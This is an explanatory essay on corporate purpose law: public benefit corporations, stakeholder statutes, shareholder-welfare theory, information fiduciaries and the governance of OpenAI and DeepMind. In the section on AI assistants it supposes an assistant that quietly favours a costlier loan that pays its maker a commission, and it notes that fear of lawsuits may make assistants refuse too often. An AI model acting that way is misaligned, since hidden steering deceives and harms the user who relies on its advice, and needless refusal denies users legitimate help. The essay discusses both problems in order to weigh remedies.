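Delaware originally made it very hard for an existing company to become a PBC. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, described in July 2020 how the legislature had lowered the barriers in two steps:

| Rules from | Vote needed to become a PBC | Vote needed to stop being one | Could opponents of joining demand cash for their shares? |
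|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of each class of shares | Two-thirds | Yes |
| 2015 | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Only in unlisted companies |
| 2020 | Majority | Majority | No |

The last change made it easier both to become a benefit corporation and to stop being one, as Sullivan & Cromwell (2020), another law firm, notes, though the first effect gets most of the attention. Before 2020, a founder with 34% of the shares could stop the others from dropping the public benefit, but now that founder would need half. Anyone who buys a majority can therefore vote to turn the company back into an ordinary one, unless its charter requires a larger vote. Connecticut lets founders adopt a clause that prevents shareholders from abandoning the status.

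Wilson Sonsini knew of no listed Delaware company that had converted to a PBC before the 2020 change, although a few companies had listed as PBCs or were about to. Veeva was the first to convert, in February 2021, with about 99% of the votes cast in favour. Its revenue grew from about $1.5 billion in the year before the conversion to $2.7 billion four years later. This suggests that a company can become a PBC without driving away investors or customers. It is weak evidence of whether the status changes decisions, because Veeva was already highly profitable and had chosen a public benefit that mostly fitted its business. No hostile bid or shortage of cash has forced its board to choose between profit and that benefit.

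Other listed PBCs have had very different results. Vital Farms, which sells eggs from free-roaming hens, more than quadrupled its revenue between 2019 and 2024. The shoe company Allbirds lost over 90% of its market value within a few years of listing in 2021, and AppHarvest, which grew tomatoes in greenhouses, went bankrupt in 2023. Many ordinary companies that listed in 2021 also collapsed, so these failures are poor evidence against the form. There are so few listed PBCs, and all of them chose the status, so nobody can reliably separate its effect on profits from the effects of industry, founders and timing.

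The evidence on venture capital is somewhat better. Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that PBCs raised more than $2.5 billion from venture capital and similar funds between 2013 and 2019, including from well-known firms that invest purely for profit. Early sceptics had expected investors to avoid companies that might put something else ahead of returns. By comparison, American start-ups raised more than $100 billion in 2019 alone, and Wilson Sonsini noted in 2020 that the vast majority of start-ups still chose the ordinary form. Anthropic has since raised many times more than all those early PBCs together. Investors clearly tolerate the form, perhaps partly because they have noticed how little it requires of a company.

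Researchers do not yet know whether PBCs do more good than similar ordinary companies, which is the most important question about them. Most PBCs are unlisted and publish little, and the Grunin Center says there is no reliable data even on which legal forms American social enterprises have chosen. Any comparison would also have to account for founders' motives, since people who found PBCs probably care more about the public to begin with.

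### The first court ruling

For 13 years no Delaware court ruled on what the duty to balance means, and the first case to reach a decision had little to do with the public. At the end of January 2025, MPower Financing, a PBC that lends money to international students, was about to break the terms of its own loans, which required it to hold $17 million in cash. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, had already lent it nearly $109 million and owned about a quarter of its shares. They offered $20 million in new financing in return for the right to convert their debt into shares at a price eventually set at $2.25, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Converting the debt would raise their stake to about 85%.

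Three directors with no ties to the funds approved the deal that March. Shareholders who together owned more than half the company had objected and asked for a vote, but the directors never held one. A group that owned nearly 30% then sued, arguing among other things that the directors' financial adviser had not searched properly for a better offer.

The judge, Nathan Cook (2026), dismissed the suit in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* The shareholders had conceded that the three directors were independent, and the company had plainly received something for its shares. The remaining question was whether the directors were properly informed. Cook held that a poor search for other offers concerned only the shareholders' money, one of the three interests a PBC's directors must balance. The complaint contained nothing about the other two. According to Morrison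 Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what kind of company MPower was.

The shareholders later argued that nothing in the record showed that the directors had balanced the three interests. Cook replied that the shareholders had to allege facts to support this, and could have asked to see the company's internal records before suing. The directors therefore won without having to show that they had considered the students. Morrison Foerster, a law firm with PBC clients, points out that the reasoning might let directors defend themselves by showing that they had considered just one of the three interests. The firm advises boards to consider all three anyway and to record that they did.

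Cook also concluded that PBC directors who sell control of their company have no Revlon duty to seek the best price, because that duty would contradict the instruction to balance interests. He left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely than ordinary decisions and ask whether the directors balanced those interests reasonably. Since he could dismiss the case without settling either point, later courts may disagree.

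### Is permission enough?

Lawyers describe the resulting duty differently. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a firm known for defending companies against takeovers, says that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, emphasise the significant protection and flexibility the ruling gives boards. Both descriptions fit the statute, but in practice the duty is close to a permission, because outsiders cannot enforce it, it rarely leads to damages, and directors need not prove they performed it.

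Yosifon warns that such freedom could make some PBCs more reckless than ordinary companies. He imagines an AI company with an environmental purpose whose board accepts severe local damage from its energy use because it believes AI's eventual benefits to the environment will outweigh the harm. Neither the people living nearby nor most shareholders could challenge that judgement under the PBC statute.

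Permission also adds little to everyday decisions, where the business judgment rule already gives ordinary directors wide discretion. It matters most when the company is for sale. Suppose a PBC with 100 million shares runs a free medical website, and its board has decided to sell. One bidder offers $60 a share and would close the site, while another offers $55 and would keep it open. An ordinary board would have to favour the $60 bid. If Cook is right, a PBC's board could recommend the $55 bid and ask its shareholders to give up $500 million for the site's users. Some lawyers call this protection a "sweet pill", by analogy with the poison pill.

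Directors may prefer the lower bid for worse reasons, such as a promise that they can keep their jobs, and they could use a vague public benefit as an excuse. The closer scrutiny that Cook left open would help in such cases. The board is also not obliged to protect the website, since the statute equally protects directors who take the $60.

Shareholders also usually make the final decision. They normally vote on a merger, so they could reject the $55 offer, or they could elect new directors who prefer the higher one. The permission is therefore most useful when a company's main shareholders share its aims, or when the board only needs time to find a buyer who will pay more and keep the site. It is least useful when the company urgently needs money. Jones predicts in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, an essay mainly about OpenAI, that investors' interests will prevail whenever capital is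 scarce. MPower's lenders did dictate terms when it ran short of cash. But nobody has shown that its students suffered, and without the money it might have had to stop lending.

The form may also have a drawback for companies that do not choose it. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider the harm its products did to the wider economy, because most shareholders also own shares in many other companies. The Delaware court rejected the argument and suggested that Meta could have chosen another legal form or rewritten its charter if it had wanted such duties. Some legal scholars had feared that once a separate form existed for companies with a public purpose, judges might find it easier to hold all other companies to profit alone. The fear is probably exaggerated in Delaware, whose courts took a strict view of ordinary companies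 in the Revlon and craigslist cases, years before the state had a PBC law.

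## Proposals to change whom directors and products must serve, 2016 to 2026

A company becomes a benefit corporation only if its owners want it to, but other reformers would change whom companies serve whether or not the owners ask for it. Some would require all directors to consider workers and the public. Others would keep the duty to shareholders but broaden it to cover everything shareholders care about, or everything they own. A third group would leave directors' duties unchanged and make companies owe loyalty to the people who use their products.

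### Stakeholder duties in Britain and elsewhere

Section 172 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to do what they believe, in good faith, will most likely make the company succeed for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so, they must "have regard to" matters including long-term consequences, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. Lawyers call this enlightened shareholder value, because the interests of other groups matter mainly when serving them benefits shareholders. A British board choosing between Project A and the version of Project B that pays 2 would have to consider the people who stand to gain 30, but it could still choose A.

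*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a comparison of company laws, places such statutes on a scale from shareholder primacy to full concern for stakeholders, the people a company affects other than as its owners. Several countries have moved along it:

| Country | Year passed | What the law tells directors |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2006 | They must promote the company's success for shareholders, with regard to other groups |
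| India | 2013 | They must act in the best interests of the company, its employees, its shareholders and the community, and protect the environment |
| Canada | 2019 | They may consider employees, retirees, consumers and the environment, among others |
| New Zealand | 2023 | They may consider matters other than profit |

The Indian wording is much stronger than the Canadian, but stronger wording helps stakeholders only if someone can enforce it. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes employees' ability to do so as "exceptionally limited". In Britain, normally only the company can sue its directors, though a shareholder can sue on its behalf with a court's permission. In 2023, ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, asked for permission to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. The High Court refused, partly because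 directors have to weigh climate risk against many other things and judges are badly placed to do it for them.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic US senator, proposed going much further in her Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018. Companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue would need a federal charter, and their directors would have to balance the interests of everyone the company affects, much as a PBC's directors must. Employees would elect at least 40% of the board. Directors and executives could not sell company shares within five years of receiving them. The government could revoke the charter of a company that repeatedly and seriously broke the law. Congress has not passed the bill.

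The bill's elected worker directors best answer the question Berle asked in 1932, which was who would make managers serve anyone besides shareholders. A worker director who ignored the workforce could lose the next election. Germany has had such directors for decades, and a 1994 reform let economists test their effect. Newly founded stock corporations no longer had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, while slightly older ones still did. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared the two groups in 2021 and found that worker directors had no effect on wages and that companies with them invested at least as much as the others.

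This suggests that worker directors are unlikely to scare off investment or to transform a company. Workers' interests can also differ from the public's. At a social media company that pays its engineers partly in shares, the staff may want more advertising revenue as much as investors do.

### What the Business Roundtable's signatories did

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, endorsed shareholder primacy in 1997. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new statement committing them to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, called it "a marketing ploy with no real bite", as Fortune (2021) reported. The State Financial Officers Foundation (2024), a group of mostly Republican state treasurers and auditors, complained that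 the signatories had listed shareholders last.

In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, the Harvard law scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) checked whether the signatories had changed anything in the two years after the statement. They collected more than 600 documents from the 128 listed American companies that had joined. Almost 100 had updated their governance guidelines, which set out what the board is for, but hardly any had changed the language about the company's purpose. Most of the updated guidelines explicitly reaffirmed shareholder primacy. Companies commonly paid directors partly in shares, but Bebchuk and Tallarita found none that tied directors' pay to the company's treatment of other stakeholders.

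Shareholders at 26 of the companies submitted proposals about putting the statement into practice. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most replied that signing had never required them to treat stakeholders differently. An earlier article, *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021), also reported that most chief executives signed without asking their boards, which suggests they did not think they were changing their companies' purpose.

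Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared the signatories' claims with data on their practices and found no evidence that they lived up to the statement. Documents alone cannot rule out that these companies already treated people well and so had nothing to change, but this finding weakens that defense.

Bebchuk and Tallarita attribute the lack of change to incentives. If a director with $1 million in company shares approves a pay rise for warehouse staff that lowers the share price by 2%, the director loses $20,000 and gains nothing from the workers' higher pay. Legal permission to consider workers does not change that loss. Most American states passed laws in the 1980s and 1990s that let directors consider groups other than shareholders when selling a company. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) report that directors in those states bargained for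 shareholders and for themselves, but made little use of their power to protect anyone else. This is a bad sign for PBCs too, since permission to accept a lower bid for the public's sake is one of their main features.

Their other objection, like Berle's, concerns accountability. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, had said in 2019 that "accountability to everyone means accountability to no one". A board can defend closing a factory as protecting customers from higher prices, or keeping it open as protecting workers. If it runs the company badly, it can point to whichever group did best. Bebchuk and Tallarita suspect that some executives like stakeholder governance for this reason, and because it might persuade legislators that new laws are unnecessary.

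Colin Mayer, a professor at Oxford, replied that Bebchuk and Tallarita should have asked which arrangement was best for society, not which was most profitable. They answered that they had asked what was best for society and had reached a different conclusion from Mayer's. They say they share the concern for stakeholders and want labour laws, consumer protection and carbon taxes.

Their evidence is persuasive about voluntary pledges but weaker against a law like Warren's, which would change who elects directors and how soon they can sell their shares. The accountability problem is also partly one of degree, because the business judgment rule already lets ordinary directors explain away most disappointing decisions.

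### Shareholders who care about more than money

Although Zingales dismissed the Roundtable's statement, he does not think companies should pursue only profit. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept Friedman's premise that executives should run a company as its owners wish, but note that those owners are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution might well want a company they own shares in to do the same.

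Friedman argued that a company should earn the money and let its owners give it away. Hart and Zingales agree about charity, because a shareholder can donate as effectively as a company can. They disagree with him when a harm costs more to undo than to avoid. A Walmart shareholder who worries about mass shootings could spend dividends on campaigns for gun control, but it might be more effective for Walmart to stop selling high-capacity magazines.

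In one of their examples, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or earn $150 and cause $60 of damage to other people. Society is $10 better off with the clean method. A shareholder who counts other people's losses at a fraction λ of their own prefers it if

100 > 150 − 60λ

which means that λ must be above 5/6. Someone who cares about strangers 90% as much as about themselves values the dirty option at $96 and votes for the clean one. At 50%, the dirty option is worth $120 and wins. Few people are as altruistic as the first shareholder, but worse harms require less altruism. If the damage were $200, any λ above a quarter would be enough.

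The same reasoning applies to benefits that a company cannot charge for. Project A pays 10 and leaves outsiders 1 worse off overall, while Project B pays 2 and leaves outsiders 30 better off. A shareholder would prefer B if 2 + 30λ is more than 10 − λ, so a λ of about 0.26 is enough. Shareholders with that λ would choose B, the socially better project, without any subsidy if they were asked.

Hart and Zingales think that takeovers can stop a company from following such wishes. Suppose the clean company is worth $100 and a bidder who cares only about money offers $120, announcing that anyone who holds out will later have to sell for $110. Each small shareholder knows that one decision will not determine the outcome, so each sells, even if most would have voted to stay clean. The bidder switches to the dirty method, which makes the company worth $150, and gains $30. A bidder with a conscience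 who bought a dirty company for $150 and cleaned it up would lose $50. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They accept that later court rulings and poison pills have made this kind of bid much harder, but think drift continues because boards mistakenly believe they must maximise the share price.

Their main remedy is to let shareholders vote on company policy. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* explains that they see little risk in this because shareholders who want only profit will reject any costly proposal, and managers cannot present their own causes as the owners' wishes. American rules have often kept such questions off the ballot. In 1951 a federal court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a shareholder's proposal to desegregate its buses. Regulators later allowed votes on major policy issues, but companies and shareholders still disagree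 about which issues qualify.

Shareholder votes would not change every company or represent everyone. The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so they would have most of the influence. Most investors also own shares through funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf, although BlackRock and Vanguard now let some clients choose a voting policy. At Meta, Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders combined. Hart and Zingales also acknowledge that customers may leave a company that restrains itself for a rival that doesn't, a problem Meta raised about teenagers.

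### The case against Meta's directors

Some shareholders have a selfish reason to object when a company causes harm, because the harm can lower the value of their other shares. Suppose an investor has $100,000 in a fund invested across the whole stock market, including $2,000 in one large technology company. If a decision raises that company's value by 5% and lowers the value of all the others by 0.2%, the investor gains $100 and loses $196.

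This idea was the basis of James McRitchie's 2022 lawsuit against Meta's directors. McRitchie, a veteran shareholder campaigner, had the support of The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that wants investors to protect the market as a whole, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024). Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most of them also owned large parts of the rest of the market. McRitchie argued that directors therefore owed a duty to shareholders as diversified investors, and that Meta had pursued engagement at the expense of the wider economy. He also claimed that Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest because so much of their own wealth was in Meta. If a court accepted this claim, the directors would lose the protection of the business judgment rule and have to prove that their decisions were fair.

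In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Meta's directors did not deny managing the company for its own value. They argued that Delaware law required it, and the judge, Travis Laster (2024), agreed. Directors owe duties to the company and to its stockholders in their capacity as owners of that company. Laster thought this was so basic that no Delaware court had ever needed to say it. Delaware Supreme Court rulings, including *Revlon*, rested on the same assumption, so he had no power to change it.

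He also doubted that the change would be wise. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock had shown that what is good for a diversified investor can be bad for the public. For example, if one of two airlines with the same shareholders cuts its fares, it might gain 20 while its rival loses 30 and passengers gain 40. The public benefits, but the shareholders are 10 worse off, so directors who served them as diversified investors would keep fares high. Such directors could also ignore any harm that doesn't reduce company profits, and a teenager's misery might barely affect the value of an index fund.

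Laster accepted that companies harming outsiders was "a serious concern", but thought Delaware company law was the wrong way to address it. Companies can incorporate in any state, so those that disliked a stricter duty could leave. (Tesla moved to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package.) He preferred regulation, and stressed that Delaware law supports regulation by forbidding directors to break the law for profit, even when the fine would be smaller than the gain.

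Laster drafted a sample charter clause for companies that want to serve diversified investors. Meta could not adopt it without Zuckerberg's votes.

The views of Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, show how much the case for changing company law depends on whether regulation works. In articles from 2012 and 2015, which Laster quoted at length, Strine told reformers to demand stronger laws instead of expecting profit-seeking companies to restrain themselves. By 2021 he had concluded that companies' political power made such laws much harder to pass, so it was natural for reformers to turn to company law. With two co-authors, he endorsed the possibility of a federal rule that would turn listed companies into public benefit corporations with worker representatives, much as Warren had proposed.

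### Loyalty to users

Doctors, lawyers and other professionals owe their clients fiduciary duties, partly because clients cannot judge the work themselves and have to reveal private information. Balkin (2015), a law professor at Yale, argued that many online companies are in a similar position because they know a great deal about their users, keep their own operations secret and encourage people to trust them. He called such companies information fiduciaries and developed the idea in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* in 2016.

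Technology companies' duties to their users might be narrower than a doctor's duties to patients. A 2016 article by Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a map app that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid for it. The app could still show advertisements, but it could not present the paid route as the best one. Balkin also hoped that recognizing such duties would help privacy laws survive First Amendment challenges, since governments can already stop a lawyer from revealing a client's secrets.

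The idea was popular for a while. In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would have put it into federal law. Pozen (2019) noted in *Balkanization on Balkinization* that even Zuckerberg had sounded supportive. Pozen himself did not support the idea, and he wrote the main critique of it with Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission.

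Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, questioned whether companies like Facebook could serve as information fiduciaries. Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. *Symposium*, Khan and Pozen's own summary, adds that a company whose only paying customers are advertisers has little reason to put users first. A doctor also needs to know patients' secrets to treat them, whereas Facebook could connect friends without tracking them across the internet. Khan and Pozen consider Facebook's business model and dominance the real problems, and fear that a comforting label would distract lawmakers from both.

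Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, gives a good answer to the legal part of this objection. The new duty would bind the company, and directors must keep the company within the law. If misleading users about a route were illegal, directors would have no duty to do it for shareholders, however much the restaurant paid. Many asset managers have both shareholders and clients to whom they owe loyalty, and Tuch finds no sign that courts regard this as an impossible conflict. Laster's later remarks about directors who break the law for profit support Tuch's reading.

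The economic part is harder to answer. Facebook would still earn more from longer visits, so it would have an incentive to interpret its duty narrowly. A duty of loyalty that ruled out targeted advertising would end the company's main business, which Balkin did not want, but one that ruled out only obvious betrayals, such as the paid route, would still allow most engagement ranking. Tuch concedes that supporters need to specify what the duty would require.

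Congress has not passed the Data Care Act. India's 2023 data protection law calls companies that decide how to use personal data "data fiduciaries", but their obligations mostly concern consent, security and accuracy. The law does not impose a general duty to put users' interests first.

### Should an AI assistant owe its user loyalty?

AI assistants have revived the idea. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that a product designed to talk like a trusted adviser should meet an adviser's standards. This argument rests on how the product behaves towards the user, whereas Balkin's rested mainly on the information companies hold. The assistant would have to act in the user's interest, disclose or avoid conflicts of interest, keep what it learns private, and not prolong a conversation at the expense of the user's mental health.

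Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for help choosing between two otherwise identical loans. One costs $600 in interest, while the other costs $900 and pays the assistant's maker a $50 commission. Erickson notes that conversational AI currently owes users no fiduciary duty, so the assistant could favour the $900 loan without the user's knowledge. Under the proposal, it would at least have to disclose the commission, and it might have to decline to advise if the conflict were serious enough. Researchers have started to measure such conflicts in chatbots.

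An assistant that answers questions about someone's debts or symptoms is much more like a doctor or lawyer than a social network is, so one of Khan and Pozen's objections is much weaker when applied to it. The incentive problem depends on who pays. A company funded by subscriptions can afford to recommend the $600 loan, but one funded by commissions has the same problem as Facebook.

Some evidence from finance suggests that fiduciary duties can improve advice. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, in American states with different rules for brokers. Where brokers owed their clients a fiduciary duty, clients' returns were about a quarter of a percentage point higher, after adjusting for risk. Regulators can compare annuities by their fees and returns, but there is no similar measure for much of what people ask an AI assistant.

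Disclosure alone may do little. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Similarly, a user who sees a notice about a commission might still choose the $900 loan.

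Erickson also considers the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a tool such as a hammer, and replies that the duty could fall on the company that designs and sells the assistant. He is less certain about users who want something bad for them. He thinks an assistant could explain the risks of vaping and still answer a question about vapes, but he does not say when it should refuse instead of advising. A company afraid of lawsuits might make its assistant refuse too often.

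## OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI: attempts to bind AI companies to a mission, 2014 to 2026

Some AI founders tried to commit their companies to the public good without waiting for new laws. They thought AI might become dangerous or make its owners extraordinarily rich, and they doubted that a board elected by shareholders would handle either well. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI therefore tried to put someone other than shareholders in charge.

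### DeepMind's talks with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold DeepMind, their London AI company, to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Google promised to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. It never announced who sat on the board, and the founders soon wanted a stronger safeguard.

In 2021, the Wall Street Journal described the long negotiations between DeepMind and Google. DeepMind's leaders believed that no single company should control the kind of AI they hoped to build. They wanted a legal structure without shareholders, like those British charities often use, and continued research funding from Google. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, they told staff about the plan to separate from Google. In April 2021, they told staff that the talks had ended without a deal.

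Google had little reason to grant DeepMind independence, since it already owned the company and was covering its losses. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Founders who want independence have the most bargaining power before they sell. After the sale, DeepMind's founders could threaten little except to leave.

DeepMind still did a great deal for the public under Google's ownership, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a clear case of a listed company paying for a Project B. DeepMind began giving away AlphaFold's predictions in July 2021, three months after the talks ended. The free database covered about 200 million proteins a year later, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024.

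DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3, a 2024 version more useful for designing drugs. It withheld the code for six months and barred commercial use, while Isomorphic Labs, a sister company, used the program to develop medicines. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. An independent DeepMind could have kept such a pledge for its own technology.

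### OpenAI's profit cap

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. It had no shareholders, and its directors had a duty to serve its charitable purpose. The founders and other backers pledged $1 billion but gave far less. Musk put in $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could own stakes in this company, but their returns were capped. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI also promised to exclude artificial general intelligence (AGI) from its commercial licences. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms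 humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI's first investors could make up to 100 times what they put in. If a $10 million investment earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

The cap could make investors more cautious, but only if OpenAI was already extremely successful. Suppose the $10 million stake is on course to return $1 billion, and a rushed product launch would turn that into either $10 billion or nothing, with equal chances. Without a cap, the launch is worth $5 billion on average, so an investor who cares only about money would favour it. With the cap, the investor can't collect more than $1 billion, so the launch is worth only $500 million on average and waiting is better. But if the stake is on course to return $50 million and the launch would bring $500 million or nothing, the cap makes no difference.

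OpenAI could also change the caps. It had said that later investors would get lower caps, but The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 620 times after a decade.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a different limit, the windfall clause. A company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy. In one of their illustrations, the company gives away none of its profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion, a company with a yearly profit of $90 billion would give nothing, and one with a yearly profit of $2 trillion would give $209 billion.

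The windfall clause depends on how large the company becomes, while OpenAI's cap depended on how early each person invested. Someone who invested when OpenAI was worth $500 billion would not reach a hundredfold return until it was worth $50 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that directors of an ordinary Delaware company could lawfully sign the clause, because it would probably cost nothing for years and might earn goodwill immediately. No leading AI company is known to have signed one. The clause would also leave shareholders in control, so they could still make dangerous decisions, although the company would have to share the proceeds.

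### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They clearly had the power to do so. No investor could outvote them, and they had no duty to make a profit.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign. Microsoft, which had invested more than $10 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered them all jobs. Altman was back on 22 November, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

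The employees had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a valuation of about $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier that year. Shares worth $1 million at the old price would fetch about $2.8 million, but only if the sale went ahead. Money may not have been the main reason for the revolt, though. Many employees admired Altman, and the board barely explained its decision to them.

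The threat would also have worked on directors who cared nothing about money. If they had refused to give in, most of OpenAI's researchers might have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, a listed company with no charitable mission, leaving the board in control of an organisation that could no longer do much.

People involved still disagree about why the board removed Altman. The board said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed him, later said that he had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given inaccurate information about safety procedures. Ilya Sutskever, another of the four and OpenAI's chief scientist, had written a long memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever then changed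 sides and signed the employees' letter.

Some outsiders suspected that a dispute about safety or the speed of commercialisation had led to Altman's dismissal, and Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a possible breakthrough. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

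If WilmerHale was right, the episode was not a direct contest between safety and profit, but it is still good evidence about who held power at OpenAI. The board could not dismiss a chief executive it distrusted, so it would probably have struggled to dismiss one for moving too fast.

### The conversion that stopped halfway

The 2019 structure soon made it harder to raise more money. In October 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let them ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would receive shares and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education, but would give up control.

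OpenAI could recapitalize only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated, did not object. An attorney general represents the people a charity exists to help. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

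On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later it was still defending itself against the petition, which it said contained "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Jennings's office attributes the change of plan to pressure from her and Bonta.

OpenAI completed the reorganisation on 28 October 2025 and removed the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

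Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. OpenAI never published the total of its caps, but suppose they added up to $1 trillion and the nonprofit would have received everything above that:

| What OpenAI eventually pays its owners | Nonprofit's part with the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
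| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these numbers, the nonprofit gets more from its shares than it would have under the caps, unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.35 trillion. The founders designed the caps for a future in which AI made the company extremely rich, and the nonprofit lost most of its claim to the profits in that future. It has rights to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up for some of the loss. But new share issues reduce its percentage, which was about 22.5% by late 2026.

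The Foundation has been slow to spend its new wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it made about $41 million in grants that year. In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

Microsoft also gained, keeping rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI, which the original structure had reserved for the nonprofit and humanity. In return, it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). Without exclusivity, Microsoft is somewhat less able to threaten OpenAI as it could have in 2023.

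### What the attorneys general obtained

The two attorneys general attached about 20 conditions, which make OpenAI quite different from an ordinary PBC:

| | Ordinary Delaware PBC | OpenAI since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | Shareholders | The nonprofit's board |
| What directors consider on safety | The public benefit, the people affected and shareholders' money | Only the mission |
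| Who can halt a product | The company | The company or the nonprofit's safety committee |
| Progress reports | To shareholders, every two years | To the public, every year |
| Attorney general's role | None under PBC law | Advance notice of major changes and regular meetings |

OpenAI's nonprofit chooses the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC) through a special class of shares called Class N. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or let other shareholders vote on directors.

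In decisions about safety and security, the PBC's directors are barred from considering shareholders' financial interests. Suppose a three-month delay to a new model would cost OpenAI $2 billion and slightly reduce the risk of a serious cyberattack. An ordinary PBC's board could weigh the $2 billion against the risk, but OpenAI's board may consider only whether the delay serves the mission. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also stop a release that OpenAI's own risk rules would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

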